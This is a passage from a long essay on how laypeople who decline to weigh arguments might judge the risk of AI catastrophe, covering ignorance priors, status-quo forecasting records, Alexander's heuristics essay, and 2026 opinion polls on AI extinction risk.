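- extinction, survival under a permanent loss of control, or neither: the chance is 2/3;
- catastrophe, great benefits without catastrophe, or little change: the chance is 1/3.

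A person with no information has no reason to prefer one list to another. Alexander objects to counting alien scenarios because they aren't equally likely or detailed, but the same objection applies to his own rule.

If he limited the rule to statements like the one about bloxors, which nobody understands well enough to divide up, it wouldn't apply to AI catastrophe, since anyone who understands that phrase knows something about it. Alexander himself did not give AI catastrophe a 50% chance. In 2023 he put the chance of extinction at 33%. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he estimated the chance of a related event, giving a 20% chance that the first AIs humanity could no longer stop will want to eliminate it.

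His criticism of Cowen doesn't depend on the 50% rule. If ignorance doesn't justify any particular probability, it doesn't justify a low one, so someone who calls catastrophe a "distant" possibility must be relying on something other than ignorance.

### The plunge without the fallacy

Cowen called Alexander's essay a "gross misrepresentation" in *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He complained that it ignored historical reasoning, competition with China and his main point, that AI is coming anyway. He said it also left out Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty so deep that nobody can attach probabilities to it. *Wizards and prophets of AI*, an essay on the Progress Forum, attributes a similar position to AI optimists in general.

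This suggests a better version of his argument, one that leaves out the chance of catastrophe. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground. In his view, decades of American dominance and slow technological change are ending whatever happens, so a country that refuses AI will face the upheaval without the benefits, and perhaps with China in the lead. He adds that safety work needs more advanced systems to study. He supports research on making AI do what people intend, and has paid for some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

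Stated this way, the argument isn't the safe uncertainty fallacy. It also counters the opposite inference, from "we don't know" to "we should stop". Hanson (2023) observes in *What are reasonable AI fears* that if we shouldn't risk going anywhere unfamiliar, we should stop changing altogether.

But the argument only works if Cowen knows that China would go ahead alone, that international agreements would fail, and that the good from AI will, as he puts it, considerably outweigh the bad. These are medium-term predictions about a radical technology, which he says nobody can make. Even if AI is inevitable, that doesn't settle what to do about it. Aschenbrenner agrees that AI is coming and that America should stay ahead, and he concludes that the country needs an enormous research effort to keep AI under control. He recalls a German health minister who said in March 2020 that covid was nothing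 to worry about, then said within days that it was inevitable, and recommended doing nothing both times.

Aschenbrenner also reports that a year earlier Cowen had been just as agnostic about the pace of AI progress, and that events had proved him wrong. Aschenbrenner says some of the people who foresaw that progress now worry about controlling AI. Their record deserves some weight, though predicting that AI will improve is a different skill from predicting that it will escape control.

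Since then Cowen has made firmer predictions. In the summer of 2026 he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI. He also signed a statement, discussed in the Cato Institute's *AI must we act now*, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. At a conference in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he said flatly that AI would not bring mass unemployment. He could consistently think that jobs are easier to forecast than extinction, but he would then be agnostic about much less than he said he was in 2023.

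Cowen (2026), in *Mistakes in financial economics*, came closest to the conclusion he had accused Alexander of inventing. He was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who had explained that he did not bet against the stock market because AI would most likely cause a boom, and because the bet would be pointless if AI killed everyone, which he thought it might. Cowen recommended spending 5,000 or 10,000 dollars a year on put options, which pay out if prices fall below an agreed level. He argued that most disasters would include a stage when markets had crashed and people were still alive to collect. Few people worried about AI buy these options, and he suggested that deep down the rest sense "it really won't be that bad after all".

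If people worried about AI don't buy put options, that is weak evidence about what they believe. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. That advice fits a belief in a long boom that might end suddenly. A person with no opinion about AI doesn't buy put options either, so Cowen's test doesn't distinguish people who have suspended judgement from people who are confident that all will be well.

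### No number, or a low one?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a more limited agnosticism in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar cases, deriving it from a reliable theory, or using personal judgement. Car insurers count past accidents, but extinction from AI has no close precedent. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can calculate how much rarer large ones should be, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander admits that his estimate of when AI might become unstoppable is "hand-wavey".

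They also argue that a track record can't show whose judgement to trust. Two hypothetical forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this habit affects only one forecast in a hundred, and even then it lowers the score only slightly. For a minimum of ε, the average loss under a standard scoring rule is roughly ε², while the random variation in an average of N scores shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. Telling the two forecasters apart therefore takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million for a minimum of 1%. So a superforecaster's excellent record on elections can't show whether 1% or one in a million is the better estimate for AI.

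All of this supports having no number. It counts against the graduates' 1 in 30 million as much as against an expert's 10%.

But Narayanan and Kapoor then give reasons why published estimates may be too high. For example, people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why the estimates could be too low, but find them less persuasive and leave them out. They justify this by arguing that high estimates are used to support restrictions on people's freedom, so whoever wants the restrictions must defend the estimates. Like Cowen's demand for a better case, this is a standard for when a government may act, and it leaves open how likely the catastrophe is.

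The essay therefore gives a layperson little reason to settle on a low number. It doesn't tell them to ignore forecasts either, since it accepts that these may help companies and other private decision makers. For governments, it recommends policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. One reader asked whether, given the uncertainty, the policies should also be worthwhile if the risk is high. The reader also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, when they think so little can be known about that risk.

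### To the baths or up a mountain

A person with no probability estimate for AI risk still has to vote and choose a job. Ancient critics raised this problem against sceptics who claimed to suspend judgement about everything. According to Plutarch, the Epicurean Colotes asked why such people go to the baths instead of up a mountain, and why they walk to the door instead of into the wall when they want to leave.

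Sextus Empiricus, a physician who probably lived in the second century AD, replied in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* that sceptics follow appearances. They walk through what looks like a door without any theory about whether things are as they look. He listed four guides to everyday life: the natural ability to perceive and think, feelings such as the hunger that leads people to food, laws and customs, and training for work such as medicine. Sceptics follow custom when they worship the gods as their neighbours do, but they hold no doctrine about the gods.

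Unlike most people who decline to assess arguments about AI, Sextus's sceptics suspend judgement because the arguments on each side strike them as equally strong, and they say they are still inquiring. Alexander was in much the same position halfway through the dispute over Velikovsky. Someone who has stopped considering the subject for good is no longer inquiring, and Friedman, who ties suspension closely to inquiry in *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), might not say that person has suspended judgement.

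Both still need some way to decide what to do, and either could use Sextus's guides. Following them mostly means conforming, as he more or less admits. In *Against the Ethicists* he considers the objection that a sceptic would be helpless if a tyrant ordered him to do something terrible. Sextus answers that the sceptic will perhaps choose according to the laws and customs he grew up with, so whether he resists depends on what those are.

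The same would be true of AI. An engineer with no opinion about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, whose colleagues build a more powerful model every year, would help to build the next one. If his friends all gave money to AI safety research, he might give some too. His training could also lead him to act differently from his colleagues. If he had been taught to demand proof that a bridge will stand, he might demand similar proof for an AI system, without believing that it will fail. So people who suspend judgement don't always carry on as usual, but what they do depends on habits and companions they may never have chosen with AI in mind.

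These guides work best for dangers that people have met before. Sextus let sceptics treat smoke as a sign of fire because they had seen the two together, but he did not let them draw conclusions about things that nobody could ever observe. A sceptic could therefore flee a burning house without a theory of combustion. But nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so sceptics have no experience linking any warning sign to one.

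## Falling back on things continuing as they are

Computers have improved for decades, and people have warned about them for almost as long, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Some people take that as a reason not to expect one. This is the status-quo presumption that the future will resemble the recent past "unless someone shows otherwise". Unlike people with no opinion, they are making a prediction, and they can make it without remembering what they used to think about AI.

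The presumption that things will continue as they are resembles status-quo bias and normalcy bias but differs from both. Status-quo bias is a preference for the present state of affairs, as when someone stays with an expensive energy supplier because switching feels risky. The presumption is only an expectation, so a man who hates his job and assumes he will still have it next year makes the presumption without having the bias. Normalcy bias means underreacting to a threat that has already begun, as when office workers finish their emails while the fire alarm rings. Assuming that morning that the office would not burn down was sensible, even if it did burn down.

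People disagree about whether there are already warning signs of danger from AI. A person who has declined to assess the arguments also has difficulty presuming that things will continue as they are "unless someone shows otherwise". They can only learn from events, and human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. If they want the presumption to be open to correction, they have to decide beforehand which lesser events would count against it.

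### Betting on no change

The presumption that things will continue as they are has a surprisingly good record. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts from its 2022 tournament on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants with two rules, one that always forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule.

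The college graduates who answered some of the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would be about the third percentile. So a layperson who answered "no change" to every question would have beaten most other laypeople and done at least as well as a typical professional.

The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. On two questions about green technology, for example, progress was slower than both superforecasters and experts expected, and the experts were further off. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the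 machines captured 0.01 million.

Good forecasters commonly begin with the base rate of change. To estimate whether a prime minister will lose office this year, for example, they first look up how often prime ministers lose office in a given year, then adjust for the particular case. A layperson who doesn't trust their own adjustments could reasonably stop at the base rate.

Predictions of technological upheaval also have a poor record. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, recalls reviewing well-known futurists' forecasts in 2022 and finding both the predictions and the reasoning behind them generally wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a historical tendency to place artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, some 15 to 25 years in the future, and for decades anyone who ignored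 such forecasts was right.

### Prophets and conquistadors

*The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022) applies the same reasoning to AI catastrophe. Briggs imagines a man who announces that God is coming to earth, maybe in 200 years but maybe in 20. The man says that if humanity prepares, it will have heaven on earth, and if it doesn't, everyone will die or suffer something worse. Briggs thinks most arguments for investing heavily in AI safety have this form, and gives them very close to zero weight because humanity has heard many such claims and every one so far has been wrong. Surveys of experts in the worried community would not change Briggs's mind much, since deferring to the believers would have misled people in the earlier cases too.

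deBoer argues in *The Rage of the AI Guy* that everyone who predicted the end times thought they were the exception. This is his answer to the objection that people worried about AI have better reasons than the prophets had. His answer carries weight with a person who has declined to assess the arguments, because they cannot judge whose reasons are better.

Readers of Briggs's essay mostly disputed the reference class. One listed other warnings that would have sounded wild: a physicist in 1942 describing atomic weapons, a doctor in January 2020 asking to lock down a province, and an Aztec scout in 1519 reporting strangers in giant boats. In the reader's telling, Aztec priests had wrongly warned for years that the sun might not rise, so anyone who had learned from them to ignore alarming news would have ignored the Spanish too.

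Readers also objected that the record may contain fewer independent failures than it seems to. Most religions are not especially messianic, and much of the material comes from Christianity. A hundred failed predictions within one tradition are weaker evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. Someone also pointed out that warnings about climate change can follow the same pattern of human greed, approaching disaster and a harmonious life for those who change their ways, and that this resemblance is a poor reason to doubt climate science.

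Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, and no invention has caused it. Neither fact is much evidence about how likely extinction is, because nobody would be alive to observe it if it had happened. The failed predictions do show that people raise this alarm easily, which is a reason to discount it.

Briggs later drew a narrower conclusion in the comments. He still thought that messianic claims about AI were very likely wrong, but suggested that people from cultures steeped in messianic stories may use them to express their hopes and fears about AI. He did not think this justified complacency.

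### A guard who is right on 999 nights in 1,000

Alexander's *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), an essay on his current blog Astral Codex Ten, is about rules that are almost always right but have almost no value. In one example, a security guard works at a pillow shop that hardly anyone would want to rob. Every noise he checks turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but the owner could replace him with a rock that has "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

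An example with invented costs shows the problem with judging the guard by how often he is right. Suppose burglars come on one night in 1,000, an undetected burglary costs the owner $50,000, and calling the police costs $100 and always prevents the loss. A second guard investigates noises and calls the police on the night of the burglary and on 20 quiet nights. A third calls them every night.

| Guard | Nights right, out of 1,000 | Burglaries stopped | Cost to the owner |
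|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "no burglar" | 999 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Investigates noises | 980 | 1 | $2,100 |
| Always says "burglar" | 1 | 1 | $100,000 |

The guard who investigates is wrong twenty times as often as the one who never looks, but he saves the owner almost $48,000. A hit rate weights every night equally, even though most of the money depends on one night. The guard who always says "no burglar" also tells the owner nothing, because he would say it whether or not there was a burglar. In Bayesian terms, his answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.

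The same is true of the guard who always says "burglar", and he costs even more. So the example does not support believing every warning. The second guard is useful because he can tell a suspicious noise from an ordinary one, however imperfectly. A person who declines to assess arguments is saying that they can't make this kind of distinction. They can only choose a fixed policy, and the right one depends on the stakes. If the chance of a burglary on a given night is one in 1,000, calling the police every night is worth it only if a burglary costs more than 1,000 times as much as a call. Here it costs only 500 times as much, so calling every night isn't worth it. But for an event that might kill everyone, a precaution could easily be worth taking if it were cheap enough.

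A longer run of quiet nights would not help much. In another of the stories on Astral Codex Ten, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's advisers look for signs of an eruption and occasionally raise false alarms. Others secretly consult a rock that reads "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING", and win promotion because they are always right. After 500 years, only the advisers who use the rock are left, and then the volcano erupts and kills everyone. The chance of such a volcano staying quiet for 500 years is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%, so the advisers were more likely than not to have a perfect record despite the danger.

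Alexander worries most about false confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure that a danger won't materialise might consult several experts, hear them all agree, and become 99.999% sure. If the experts were only applying the same rule, the person has lowered their estimate of the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 without any new evidence.

Scott Alexander's examples of rules that are almost always right include "this potential threat won't destroy the world". He recommends such rules to people who are often tempted by ridiculous-sounding ideas, which fits what he wrote about epistemic learned helplessness in 2013. He objects when people rely on them even though their job is to notice the exceptions. A layperson doesn't have that job for AI, and can plan a pension or a holiday on the assumption that next year will be much like this one. But as a voter they help to decide whether anyone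 has the job, and a long run without disaster is a bad reason to leave it unfilled.

### How the presumption has done on AI

The accuracy check that was so kind to the no-change rule overall also covered four milestones in AI. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute gives these figures for the probabilities that participants had assigned in 2022 to what then happened:

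| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' four misses are better counted as one bad surprise, because all four outcomes depended on the rapid improvement of language models. Multiplying their four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but that would be a fair measure of their error only if the outcomes were independent. Anyone who had forecast no change in these scores would still have been further off than the superforecasters.

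Forecasters kept making this mistake after the first surprises. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that 33% was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

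Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd, who writes about AI and had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, included his own wrong forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student days. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

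The largest forecasting error was in mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

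However, Todd and most other forecasters had also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by this point. Someone who assumed in early 2025 that ordinary economic life would continue has so far been right.

The optimists look worse on a website that grades famous predictions. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five, and only the Olympiad gold had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their fame are a tiny, unrepresentative sample, and the result does not really contradict Todd's finding that what company leaders promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. A strict grader would mark the late arrivals as failures, but someone who had assumed nothing would happen would have been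 more wrong.

### Asking the same people twice

If the presumption is sensible, people who hold it should give it up gradually as evidence of change accumulates. The institute's panel offers a way to look for this, because its members answer some questions more than once. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations who answer monthly surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

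In summer 2025 the panel forecast how much AI would have affected society by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The panel answered again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average levels for the people who answered both times:

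| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters, who had been more cautious than the experts, moved about twice as far as the experts did and halved the gap between the two groups. People who start from the base rate and then take notice of new evidence ought to behave this way. The public started lowest and hardly moved, so its distance from the experts grew. These are averages, and most individuals changed little. 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, and 11% went down by more than one level.

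The public group is not a random sample of Americans. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, most of its roughly 1,400 members had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, which can correct for too many graduates, for example, but probably not for too many people who enjoy answering questions about the future. Careless answering doesn't seem to explain the public's low expectations. Murphy and colleagues compared members who had forecast accurately in other studies with members who had not, and neither group consistently expected more progress.

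These answers are weak evidence that the public presumed things would continue as they are. An average of 7.25 means they expected AI to matter rather more than credit cards did, so they did expect change. They may also have barely changed their views because they had heard less of the year's news about AI, rather than because they heard it and presumed it would make no difference.

### Which things, and continuing how?

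The institute's two mechanical rules are both ways of expecting things to continue. One is to predict that a quantity will stay at its present level, and the other is to predict that it will keep changing as it has been. The two rules give the same prediction for the height of a mountain but very different ones for AI. Luu holds a version of the presumption that favours change, which is that people who call something impossible when it is already happening are probably wrong.

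Someone extending a trend also has to decide what the trend is. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 2% to 4% in a year. "The same again" could mean another two points, giving 6%, or another doubling, giving 8%. Todd says he went wrong partly by thinking in points. On the curve that AI scores had been following, going from 2% to 4% was as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

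The forecast also depends on which past period one extrapolates from. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster pace would last or drop back to the older one. He often forecast something halfway between the two, which seems reasonable given his uncertainty. The faster pace continued, so someone who looked only at the previous year would have forecast better than someone who looked at the previous ten. But nobody could have known that in advance, and anyone who extrapolates from the most recent year will be wrong whenever a burst of progress ends.

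Until now, AI systems have improved quickly, people have remained in charge of everything important, and the economy has grown at its usual rate. These three things may be unable to continue together. If AI kept improving until it could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people, it would be odd for the other two to stay exactly as they are. A layperson who expects ordinary life to continue must therefore assume either that AI will stop improving or that the improvement won't matter much. Both assumptions are claims about AI, and presuming that things will continue as they are gives no reason to choose one over the other.

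### Being wrong about abilities

The journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference in 2015 where most conversations were about the dangers of AI, and wrote an article criticising this preoccupation with a technology that did not exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews now considers it obvious that he was wrong. At the time, he distrusted anything that sounded like "futurism". He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outsmart people required too many leaps of imagination. He is still extremely sceptical of a forecast of 30% annual economic growth and presumes it is wrong, but he no longer gives it practically zero credence, as he would have in 2015.

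Matthews says his mistake was about how important AI would become, not about any exact estimate of the danger. A commenter on the forum copy of *The AI people have been right a lot* accepted that the worriers had been right about the trajectory of AI, but called their record on its risks "a different debate". A machine can pass every test sooner than expected and still do what people want. Faster progress might even help, if it produced better tools for keeping AI under control.

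The 2022 tournament supports keeping the two questions apart. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various risks to humanity by 2100. Only 38 questions had been settled, so the analysis could have missed a modest relationship, but there is no sign so far that the better forecasters were more or less worried than the others.

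Skill at predicting AI's abilities also does not seem to extend to predicting what people will do with them. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario's technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. Whether AI causes a catastrophe may depend heavily on how governments and companies respond to it, and a good record of predicting AI's abilities gives a layperson less reason to trust someone's forecasts of that response.

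Still, the two questions are connected, because a weak AI system could hardly take over the world. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of AI causing a disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. These estimates include disasters well short of extinction but exclude a loss of control in which few people die.

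A layperson could use these figures to work out roughly how much a mistake about AI's abilities should change their estimate of the risk. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress must be either slow or rapid, and that they once thought rapid progress 20% likely. Their estimate would have been 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the events of the past two years persuade them that rapid progress is 60% likely, the estimate rises to 6.8%, which is not quite double, even though they were badly wrong about AI.

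## Falling back on what most people seem to think

A layperson who can't tell which past trend will continue can defer to other people. Alexander half recommends this when he praises the person who never accepts a belief that sounds weird. Beliefs mostly sound weird because few people nearby hold them, so that person falls back on whatever views seem mainstream.

A layperson could come away with different ideas of the mainstream view on AI risk, depending on where she looked. An American accountant who read the polls in September 2026 would learn that most Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but her colleagues might think the idea ridiculous. If she looked to respected institutions, she would find the heads of AI companies asking for a slowdown and the president dismissing their fears. If she watched what people did, she would see them using chatbots all day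 as if nothing were wrong.

### When a crowd knows more than its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave a famous argument for trusting majorities. Suppose an odd number of people, n, answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same chance p of being right. The chance that the majority is right is:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

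Here k is the number of people who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. So people who are individually poor judges could still do well by going with the majority.

But if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 people is wrong about 98% of the time. The argument for trusting the majority applies to AI catastrophe only if ordinary people are right more than half the time on a question that divides specialists, and nobody has a record of their past answers to check.

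The argument for trusting the majority also requires people to judge independently. If 51 of the 101 people repeat whatever one television presenter thinks, the majority opinion is always the presenter's, and it is right 60% of the time instead of 98%. Something similar may have happened with AI. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The same month, a researcher at Anthropic, one of those companies, had publicly resigned over the danger to humanity. If thousands of people have heard the same few warnings, their opinions aren't thousands of separate pieces of evidence. A respondent who has declined to assess the arguments and tells the pollster what most people seem to think doesn't add separate evidence either.

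Still, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so most were probably not simply taking the companies' word for it.

People also have a selfish reason to follow the crowd. Someone who tells their colleagues that machines may kill everyone risks looking like a crank, while being wrong about AI does them almost no harm, because one person's opinion hardly affects what happens. Conforming for this reason is socially sensible, but it isn't evidence about AI. It also makes the crowd's opinion less informative, because these people are hiding what they think.

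### What Americans told pollsters

The polls of 2026 at least show what people were willing to say about AI risk. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes an online poll of 2,064 US adults that Public First ran for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September. Of these adults, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Quinnipiac published its national poll of adults two weeks later. In March, YouGov had asked Americans about the danger from technology in general.

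| Poll | Subject of the question | Worried | Not worried | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% | 45% | 14% |

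For Politico, "worried" means seeing at least a moderate risk. The remainder is 100% minus the other figures, and presumably consists of people who did not know or did not answer.

A person who followed the majority would have been narrowly unworried going by the March poll and worried going by the September ones. Public opinion may have shifted after a summer of alarming news, but the questions also differed. YouGov did not name AI and asked about something that *will* happen, while Quinnipiac asked about something that *could potentially* happen. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly say they are concerned about something that could happen.

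A layperson who follows the majority can conclude from these answers that they should worry, but not how much, because the answers don't give probabilities. One person may be very concerned about a 2% risk and another fairly relaxed about a 10% risk. When pollsters ask for percentages instead, the results depend heavily on the format, as the graduates' answers did.

The share of people without an opinion is just as unstable. Only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer about human survival, but 13% had no opinion on whether AI would do more good than harm in their own daily lives. This is probably because people can easily say whether they are concerned about something without having thought about it. When Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether AI was affecting society for better or worse, 39% chose worse and 11% better. The other half were unsure or did not answer, according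 to Lange, so a layperson who defers to popular opinion could cite this poll to justify having no opinion.

Poll answers about AI policy depend on the options offered. When Politico offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Support for slowing down looks solid, but fewer people chose a halt in the Quinnipiac poll, which also offered a slowdown, than in the Politico poll, which did not.

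The majority may also fear something different from what the technical arguments describe. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to extinction, and misuse is the less prominent one in the literature.

### Guessing what other people think

Few people look up polls before deciding what the mainstream view is. They guess from what they hear others say, so they miss opinions that people keep to themselves. Suppose six of ten colleagues at lunch privately fear AI catastrophe. If each of the six expects the others to laugh, none of them mentions it, and each leaves believing they are the only one. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A seventh colleague, who has no opinion and adopts what the group seems to think, will end up with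 the minority view.

Such mistakes can be large. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality*, asked more than 6,000 Americans whether they supported major climate policies, such as a carbon tax, and what share of Americans they thought did. Between 66% and 80% supported each policy, but the average guess was 37% to 43%. Conservatives underestimated support the most, and people in more conservative places also guessed lower, whatever their own politics.

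The study was about climate policy, so it is not evidence about AI, where people could misjudge what others think in either direction. Someone who read the news in September 2026 might have *over*estimated how many others were frightened. Researchers can measure the error by asking the same people what they think and what they believe others think, as the climate study did. The Politico poll included a roughly similar question, but about AI leaders who warn of human extinction instead of the public. About half the respondents thought these leaders believe their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

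A layperson can avoid the guesswork by reading a poll, but then has to decide whose opinions to count.

### Friends and countries

In 2023, 42% of liberal Americans and 45% of conservatives were worried that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A liberal who always sided with most other liberals would therefore have become worried without assessing any arguments, while a conservative who followed the same rule would have stayed unworried.

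Other polls show the same divide, though its size varies. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

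A circle of friends is much smaller than a political party, though, and small groups vary a lot. If each conservative had ten friends picked at random from among other conservatives, about a quarter would have six or more friends who were worried, even though most conservatives are not. Real friends resemble each other more than randomly picked ones do, so real circles probably differ from one another even more.

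Opinion differs at least as much between countries as between political parties. When Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but only 16% in South Korea were. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults and found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were mainly excited. In Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians thought the risks to society outweighed the benefits, up from 52% two years earlier. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the UK in April and found that 41% were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity.

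All of these questions were about AI in general. A South Korean could look forward to AI at work and still fear that it will eventually kill everyone. The figures show only that the general mood a person picks up from their neighbours depends on where they live.

### Watching what people do

One could reasonably give more weight to how people behave than to what they tell pollsters. Most people who say they are worried about AI go on using it. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes a Gallup study of 37 countries in which people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid for the future. Within most countries, the people who used AI most also trusted it most, but Gallup could not tell whether using AI builds trust or trust leads people to use it.

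Using a chatbot is poor evidence that someone thinks AI is safe, because worried and unworried people both have reason to use one. Someone who expects a catastrophe would not make it any less likely by writing their own emails. People who fear climate change drive to work for the same reason.

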